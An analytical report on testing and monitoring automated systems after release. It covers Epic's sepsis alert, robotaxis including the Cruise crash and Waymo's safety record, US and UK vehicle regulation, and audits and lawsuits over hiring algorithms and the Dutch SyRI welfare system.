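Under US law, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device and needs no FDA review. One condition is that doctors can examine the basis of a recommendation for themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example that does not meet this condition, because it supports time-critical decisions. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the earlier wording under which time-critical software automatically failed another condition, but it still lists sepsis alarms as devices.

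The FDA's current guidance treats this kind of software as a device. The guidance is not binding and names no products, so it does not settle whether Epic's model needed authorisation in 2018 or has received it since.

In practice, hospitals were responsible for local checking. At Michigan, an operations committee chose the threshold. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate such models, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. Many hospitals can't easily do this. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use, and that this work rarely gets funding.

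Hospitals can learn of a problem from an academic study, but they do not have to act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Some of those still using the old version may have had good local results, since it reached 0.84 at one of Wong and colleagues' sites.

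### Changed patients, missing outcomes and disputed definitions

Monitoring a hospital's sepsis alert may give different results from testing it, for several reasons, even if the hospital tested the alert carefully and nothing has gone wrong with the model.

Patients and hospitals change. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the hospital admits older patients or its laboratory buys a machine that gives slightly different readings. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something else, as when COVID-19 filled wards with feverish patients who had a new disease. In prevalence shift, the condition becomes more or less common, which can change the results even if the model works as well as before. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of Wong and colleagues' sites, the alert caught 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. About 6.4% of patients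 had sepsis, so the alert correctly flagged 0.60 × 6.4% = 3.8% of all patients and wrongly flagged 0.12 × 93.6% = 11.2%. About a quarter of the alerts were therefore correct. If sepsis became half as common and the alert's 60% and 12% rates stayed the same, 14% of the alerts would be correct.

The hospital may also learn of outcomes late or never. A patient may go home before sepsis develops and be treated elsewhere. Automated versions of Sepsis-3 usually infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so they don't count a patient whom nobody treats for sepsis. If both the alert and the doctors miss a case, the hospital's records don't show it, and the alert looks more sensitive than it is.

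The definition of sepsis may change between the test and the monitoring, as it did when Epic moved from billing codes to Sepsis-3. A hospital that compared the two versions' published results without recalculating them under a single definition would partly be measuring the change in definition.

### When treatment makes a good alert look bad

The hardest problem is that staff respond to the alert. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis under ordinary care. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40%. Staff treat the flagged patients early, which prevents sepsis in 15 of the 40. The hospital's data then show a precision of only 25%, because the 15 patients who were treated successfully are counted as false alarms.

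Measured sensitivity falls as well. If the model had missed another 20 cases, its true sensitivity would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the data would show 25 out of 45, or 56%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When treatment prompted by a model became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the model's predictive ability had not changed. In one set of simulations, measured precision was off by about 65% of its true value. A hospital that relied on these measurements might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

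Monitoring can also overstate an alert's performance. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of how hospitals identify Sepsis-3 cases, so a flagged patient becomes more likely to count as septic. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the overall sepsis rate after the new version arrived. That is somewhat reassuring, but staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version, which could have raised the earlier rate too.

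van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn of a worse possibility. If doctors withheld intensive treatment from patients whom a model expected to die, more of those patients would die, and the model would look accurate. Monitoring accuracy alone could therefore miss serious harm.

### Detecting a change over time

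Hospitals still need a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation. One method is a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could keep a running total that starts at zero, add 1 for each false alert, subtract 2 for each correct one, and never let the total fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is +1 or −2.

If precision is 40%, 100 alerts add 60 and subtract 80, so the total keeps returning to zero. If precision drops to 25%, they add 75 and subtract 50, so the total climbs. The hospital investigates when the total reaches a chosen limit. A low limit gives quick warnings but many false ones. The table shows the average time to reach the limit for a hospital with 100 alerted patients a month, assuming independent outcomes and a total that starts from zero.

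| Limit | Time between false alarms if precision stays at 40% | Time to detect a fall to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 weeks | 9 days |
| 15 | 4½ months | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 14 months | 3 weeks |

A limit of 20 seems the best of these for most hospitals, because staff who investigate a false alarm every six weeks will probably stop taking the chart seriously. All the detection times get longer if outcomes take days to confirm. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes testing the model's latest version on each new patient, a related method that economists already use for forecasts.

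A CUSUM chart can detect a fall in precision but not its cause. In the example, successful treatment cut measured precision from 40% to 25%, and a chart with a limit of 20 would raise an alarm about three weeks later. Feng and colleagues have developed a version that tries to account for treatment. But Ansari and colleagues report that simulations by Feng's group suggest this version becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is when treatment distorts the data most.

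### Correcting for treatment or withholding the alert

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measured figures instead. Suppose the hospital had 1,000 patients and the model flagged 100 of them. Doctors gave early treatment to 60 patients per 1,000 before the alert and 90 after it. If other research shows that this treatment prevents sepsis in half of the people who receive it, the 30 extra treatments prevented 15 cases, which lowered the overall sepsis rate by 0.015. Dividing this by the share of patients flagged, 0.10, yields 0.15, and adding that to the measured precision of 0.25 gives the true precision of 0.40.

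The method worked in simulations, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, and nobody can prove that an analysis has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas the new sepsis model at Michigan typically made 93 per patient. So the method can't yet be applied directly to Epic's alert.

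A more reliable option is to hide the alert for some randomly chosen patients and count how many of those flagged develop sepsis under ordinary care. The ethical problem is that, in the example, hiding 100 alerts would allow 15 cases of sepsis that early treatment could have prevented. The resulting estimate would still be fairly rough, at 40% plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would require hiding 400 alerts and allowing 60 preventable cases.

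Randomly hiding an alert is much easier to justify when nobody knows whether it works than when it is known to work. Patients at Michigan would probably have lost little if the hospital had randomly hidden the first version's alerts, because its scores were no better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis. Staff would also have had fewer false alarms to deal with. The best time for a randomised trial is therefore when a hospital introduces an alert. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding an alert raises more serious concerns once clinicians rely on it.

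Hospitals can also run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, as Tufts did in 2024. If a hospital has no alert yet, a silent trial takes nothing away from patients, though a long one delays any benefit. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for care. They ran the old version in the background after the new one took over, but staff were responding to the new version's alerts, so treatment could affect the outcomes used to judge both.

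Tracking deaths or other outcomes does not require deciding which alerts were correct, and it measures something closer to what patients care about. But deaths might fall because of the season or a change in treatment, and an accurate alert might make no difference because staff ignore it.

### Planning the monitoring before release

Much of this has to be planned before the alert goes live. A hospital cannot run a silent period once staff depend on the alert, and it will struggle to estimate the alert's effect if nobody recorded how often doctors treated patients beforehand. The people who design the test should therefore also design the monitoring, which is a good argument for a single plan. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of such a plan that requires a quarterly review, and a new validation if the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10% or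 the AUROC falls below 0.72. Such a plan should also include a way to tell whether a fall in the AUROC is due to drift or to successful treatment.

Testing and monitoring measure different things, even under a single plan. A silent test estimates how many flagged patients develop sepsis when nobody sees the alert, while monitoring records how many develop it when staff respond. Both figures are useful, and they should differ if the alert works. Even without any treatment effect, they can differ because of how alerts are counted. In the same patients, Tuttle and colleagues found that 4% of alerts were correct when counted per repeated check and 14.5% when counted per patient. A hospital that compared its own per-check 4% with a developer's per-patient 14.5% would wrongly conclude that the model's performance had collapsed.

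This limits how far hospitals can borrow from other proposals for continuous assurance. Herd and Heinemann's method for the traffic-cone detector uses observations from driving to update the confidence gained from tests. That makes sense for cones, because detecting a cone does not affect whether it is there. With the sepsis alert, the same calculation would count every case that staff prevented as a wrong prediction, so effective use of the alert would lower confidence in the model.

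## Automated vehicles, the Cruise crash and the UK approval law

Fatal car crashes are so rare that a company can hardly test for them before releasing an automated vehicle. Most of the evidence about how often these vehicles kill people therefore has to come from ordinary use, and regulators depend heavily on the companies to supply it. Each fatal crash does leave plenty of evidence, whereas a successful sepsis alert leads to treatment that can prevent the deterioration that would have shown the alert was right.

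### How many miles a test would need

Suppose a vehicle has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, and that the miles are independent. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a vehicle with that rate would get through it without a fatal crash only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

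The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The same formula gives the result of a test that has already happened. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (R-BED's formula is stricter because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%, which gives about 3.7/*n*.)

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the think tank RAND, applied this to cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and 3/*p* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

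The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show that a vehicle's death rate is low enough, and that regulators should write rules they can adapt as evidence comes in.

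### What Waymo's mileage establishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but it does not prove that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, because RAND's calculation requires zero fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. The crash counts even though nobody would blame the Waymo, because the human death rate also includes crashes that a driver could not have prevented. With one fatal crash, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

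The national death rate is also a poor comparison. It covers motorways, country roads and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's published figures come mostly from surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much better. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while its own cars had about 3. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% rarer. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can check the crash counts against reports it must file with the government. Insurance data also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer. However, Waymo's comparison is with all human drivers, including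 drunk and distracted ones, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. A good record for past versions gives some confidence in the company's methods, but the next update could still introduce a fault. Waymo therefore uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready and treats the crash data as a later check on that process. Testing and monitoring are closely linked here, but the same company runs both.

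### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi. The robotaxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had tried to pull over, which is sensible after a minor scrape but made her injuries worse.

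Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. At the time, companies had to file one report within a day of a serious crash and another after ten days. Cruise filed both, but according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, neither disclosed the dragging. California's regulators also got an incomplete account. The video they saw ended when the car first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*.

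Cruise maintained that it had shown the state the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to review the matter found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators but poor internet connections had interfered, and that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

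Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, an Associated Press story, reports that Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it filed an updated report that disclosed the dragging, and it recalled its driving software. The penalties came later:

| Who acted | When | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
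| California Public Utilities Commission | 2024 | $112,500 fine |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty, a corrective action plan and extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation |

The fines were much smaller than the settlement with the injured woman, which SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) puts at between $8 million and $12 million. The suspension did far more damage because it stopped the business. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

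One crash revealed this fault, so finding it did not take 275 million miles of driving, and Cruise could change the software once its engineers understood what had happened. Incident reports are valuable for this reason, but their value depends on details that a company might prefer to leave out. A database entry stating only that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path would have been true, but it would have suggested that the collision was mostly bad luck.

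The regulators already had the legal power to act in early October, but the Department of Motor Vehicles lacked the last part of the video. It got that part because another agency passed on the information and because it could withdraw a permit from a company that refused to cooperate. Monitoring supports legal action only if the reports are complete and somebody can compel a company to complete them. Under a voluntary reporting scheme, like some of those for medical AI, the state would have had only the incomplete video.

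### US crash reports and recalls

The United States does not require federal approval before automated vehicles go on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and that no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving. The existing standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. Some states, including California, require permits, while others require little.

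Federal control therefore comes mostly after release. Companies must report crashes under the standing order, and in 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. NHTSA can also investigate, demand information and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. For automated vehicles, a recall usually means a software update that the company sends to the whole fleet overnight.

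A recall of Waymo's software shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. By early December, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 similar violations, several of them after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. That month, Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The school district reported further violations afterwards. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent body that investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, opened its own inquiry.

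None of these violations had injured a child, so the crash-reporting order did not cover them, and the evidence came from bystanders and a school district. They also had no visible effect on Waymo's crash statistics. A fleet can have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. Somebody has to monitor compliance with that rule separately, because average crash rates will not reveal the problem until a child is hurt.

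NHTSA's settlement with Cruise went further than the general order. SFist reports that for two years Cruise had to tell the agency about documented traffic violations and all software updates. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that Cruise had to meet agency officials every quarter. If the same terms had applied to Waymo, NHTSA might have heard about the school buses from Waymo before it saw them on video. It seems odd to collect this information only from a company that has already broken the rules.

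Federal policy is changing slowly. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces the first new guidance on automated driving since 2017, which the agency intends to publish in draft one topic at a time. In February 2026, a member of Congress introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which Sidley says would expand NHTSA's authority and aim to replace state rules with a clearer federal framework. A single set of rules would make compliance much easier for companies, but Congress would also need to give NHTSA a way to suspend a fleet about as quickly as a state can. The suspension of its state permit stopped Cruise within weeks, while the federal penalty took almost a year.

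### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has chosen to approve automated vehicles before they go into use. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the Act, calls the result a "whole life" assurance system.

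A vehicle first needs type approval, which covers its technical safety and environmental standards. The Secretary of State for Transport then authorises it if it can drive itself safely and legally. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass this test once people are using it. A regulator can require data from the company and impose sanctions, including suspending or withdrawing the authorisation. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find out what happened and reduce future risk. Under the Act, their role does not include establishing blame or liability.

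The Act also makes it a crime for an authorised company to withhold safety information or give false safety information. In the Cruise case, American prosecutors had to rely on a general law about obstructing investigations. The British offence is written for such cases, and covers what a company supplies to get its authorisation as well as what it reports later.

The safety standard is that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the Department for Transport considers higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A statement of safety principles is meant to define this standard in more detail. The June draft contains ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The minister must have particular regard to the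 statement when authorising a vehicle, and must report every year on whether the vehicles in use meet it. Testing and monitoring therefore address the same claims. For example, a car that drove past a stopped school bus where that is illegal would fail the principle on obeying traffic law, even if it hit no one.

Some people who responded to an earlier request for evidence wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined to set one, for much the same reason that RAND gave. British trials will be too small for years to show statistically whether a vehicle has met such a target, and collision figures arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise. RAND's method also requires more miles of testing where human drivers kill fewer people. Britain has less than half as many road deaths per mile as the United States had in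 RAND's calculation, so the method would require around 600 million miles without a death.

The department proposes to judge automated vehicles by their behaviour. Two government agencies, one of which runs the driving test, have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to cover them. This is practical, since an examiner can see within an hour whether a car leaves enough room for cyclists. The department also assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will get safer overall. That may well be true, but examiners of human drivers need not check many things that matter for safety, such as whether a person who has felt a body under the car will stop. The Cruise car could have passed many ordinary driving tests because they do not check for this. The department's assumption will have to be tested in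 the annual report, which will have little data for the first few years.

In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported a careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low, and others doubted that vehicles could meet it. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard and that inventing one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

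Most of the UK system doesn't exist yet, so there are no results to compare with the American ones. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, and Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), a summary of correspondence with Parliament, says the government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first operational parts of the Act have taken effect, providing a legal basis for future taxi- and bus-like services. An older law from 2018 required vehicles to be on an official list before they could legally drive themselves, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

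### The UN regulation on automated driving

Type approval in Britain is likely to rely on a new international regulation. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global requirements for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as EU members, Britain and Japan. The other is a model text from which countries that have signed a separate agreement, including the United States, can choose what to adopt. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt this text as law, though it may influence American guidance.

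The version for approvals is not in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

It contains few numerical limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, describes a regulation that relies less on strict tests with a pass mark than on three other requirements:

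- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures and responsibilities for safety from development until after release. Auditors inside and outside the company check it periodically.
- It must present a safety case arguing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests, and it also examines whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible.
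- It must monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

Vehicles must also carry a recorder that stores safety data in a standard format, protects it from tampering and lets others read it. This would have mattered in the Cruise case, where the recording of the dragging existed from the first day but California had to ask for it. If national law gives a regulator the right to the recorder's data, the regulator can compare it with the company's account.

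The regulation links testing and monitoring quite closely, because one manufacturer is responsible for a single safety case that must cover both. The link between monitoring and legal action is looser. The draft guidance is still under discussion, and one proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs in May would have manufacturers analyse every reported event but state that an analysis need not lead to corrective action. That is reasonable for trivial events, since a company that had to change its software after every scrape would introduce new faults, but the manufacturer would be the first to judge which events are trivial.

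Mutual recognition adds another gap, because a country that accepts a foreign approval relies on the authority that granted it. In January, the Swiss delegate asked whether a section on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive approvals, and the British delegate replied that it applied only to the granting authority. So a car could cause problems in one country while the authority that knows its safety case best is in another.

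### Separate roles and the independence objection

A single process has the weakness that its owner may end up judging its own work. The British system tries to avoid this while keeping the stages connected, and the American one has some of the same separation without the approval stage:

| Role | United States | Great Britain, once the Act fully applies |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the vehicle | The manufacturer certifies it; some states require permits | The Secretary of State authorises it after type approval |
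| Supplying evidence from use | Companies, through mandatory crash reports | Companies, through reports and data that the regulator can require |
| Investigating without blame | NTSB, in cases it selects | Statutory inspectors |
| Stopping the vehicles | NHTSA through recalls, states through permits | The regulator, by suspending or withdrawing the authorisation |

If an authorised car in Britain dragged a pedestrian, the inspectors could conclude that the authorisation test had overlooked what cars do after a collision, and they would not have to defend the test because they did not design or apply it. Engineers might also speak more freely to inspectors who are not deciding whether to punish their employer. Aviation has separated these roles for decades. In Britain, one body investigates air accidents and another licenses airlines, and few people would want to merge them. This arrangement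 shows that the activities can be linked without one body being responsible for all of them, which weakens the case for a single process.

However, the separation is less complete than it looks, because the Secretary of State authorises the vehicles, publishes the annual report on their safety and appoints the inspectors. A minister who has promised economic benefits from self-driving cars would be reporting on a decision made in the same office. The inspectors' independence will depend partly on their budget and on whether they can publish a report that embarrasses the department.

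Separating roles also does not by itself improve the evidence. In October 2023, federal and state agencies with different responsibilities all depended on what Cruise told them, and adding another agency with the same incomplete report would not have helped. Two agencies talking to each other did help, as did the power of one of them to demand the video. This supports linking the activities, but only if the links pass on the original recordings as well as the company's summary of them.

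No-blame investigation makes it harder for inspectors to share evidence with the regulator, because engineers will stop speaking freely if they expect their interviews to be passed on. But if the inspectors share nothing, the regulator has to investigate the same crash again while the cars continue to drive. A sensible compromise would be to give both the inspectors and the regulator the video, sensor data and software logs, and to keep the interviews confidential. Cruise's regulators could have learned of the dragging from the video alone.

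The inspectors can only recommend changes, as the NTSB does in the United States. Unless somebody with power over the authorisation has to respond, a finding could be published while the same software stays on the road. Simmons & Simmons note that the government asked for views on how incident investigations should work, in a consultation that closed in March 2026, and had not yet responded. Requiring the regulator to reply within a fixed period, and to give reasons if it leaves the authorisation unchanged, would close this gap without making the inspectors responsible for enforcement.

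## Hiring tools, welfare scoring and the independent role of courts

Vehicle regulators and accident inspectors work within a process designed to keep vehicles safe, but courts are further removed. A court acts when somebody sues, and the law it applies may have little to do with what the developer tested or the regulator approved. Some therefore argue that law is not a stage of assurance, because a court judges the system, and sometimes the legislation that allowed it, from outside. A court that belonged to the assurance process would find it harder to rule that the process had examined the wrong thing.

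Hiring software is a good test of this argument. New York City has required yearly audits of some hiring tools since 2023, and a federal court in California is hearing a discrimination case against Workday, a large supplier of HR software.

### What a New York bias audit computes

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about a tool at least ten business days before using it.

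The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from the city's rules, a tool that screens CVs selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. This is slightly above the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb long used by US federal agencies, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

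The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. Some of these groups are tiny. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79 against white men. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let the auditor leave out the ratio for any group under 2% of the data, which avoids such jumps but can leave the tool's treatment of the smallest groups unchecked.

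When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, because a tool could put half the men and half the women above the median and still fill the top tenth mostly with men.

On paper, the audit connects testing and monitoring quite well, because the same calculation applies before and after release. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on test data or on other employers' results. Once the employer has enough results of its own, the auditor must work from records of real use instead of test data.

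The weakness of Local Law 144 is that it sets no pass mark for the audit, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can keep using it under this law as long as it publishes the figure. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law also expressly preserves candidates' right to sue.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers in autumn 2023 and spent up to half an hour searching each employer's website for the required documents. Across 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

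These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of staff. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. The employer decides which case applies, and outsiders cannot see how it decided, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

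The published audits were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because an audit may report twenty ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is below 0.8, and because the later study covered many more audits.

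Missing data may matter more than either figure. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. In the city's own example, 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under them, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resemble the known ones, 28% still could be.

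Some audits measured almost nothing. A few used invented test data, including one kind in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city did little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible relied on complaints, but when state auditors called the city's hotline to make one, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17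 potential problems. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through websites that run on Workday's software, and that every employer rejected him. He is suing Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Four other people over forty joined the lawsuit and gave similar accounts of submitting hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews.

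A bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 would not decide Mobley's lawsuit. The law regulates employers, and Mobley is suing the vendor. The audits also do not cover age, the subject of the most advanced part of the lawsuit, so even an impact ratio of 1.00 for every race and both sexes would be no defence to a claim that the software disadvantages people over forty.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in May by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, states that plaintiffs bringing such a claim must show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the impact. An impact ratio bears mainly on the first requirement. It can't separate the effect of the software from that of the recruiters who read its output.

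Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants, but Judge Rita Lin pointed to a feature that compares a CV with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty so that they could opt in to the age claim. At that stage a court asks little more than whether the allegations are plausible, so the order was not a finding that Workday's software discriminates.

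The timing of Judge Lin's order illustrates the independence of courts. It came about three weeks after President Trump, in April 2025, ordered the federal employment regulator and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The president could tell federal agencies which cases to pursue, but the statute remained in force and private plaintiffs could still rely on it. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

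More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which Workday opposed those classes and asked the court to break up the group bringing the age claim. Workday says that employers made the decisions, that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and configure it as they like, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any of its AI features ever scored them. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

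The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of Workday's disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says applicants reported the same results from both groups, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence that the features did not harm older applicants, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A proper comparison would need the results of all applicants, including those who got the job.

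### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court went further by rejecting the legislation behind System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined personal data from different public bodies, on matters such as work, tax, benefits and housing, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil society organisations sued the state, and The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), held that the rules governing SyRI violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life. The American Society of International Law reports that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI.

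The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight benefit fraud, but objected that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked.

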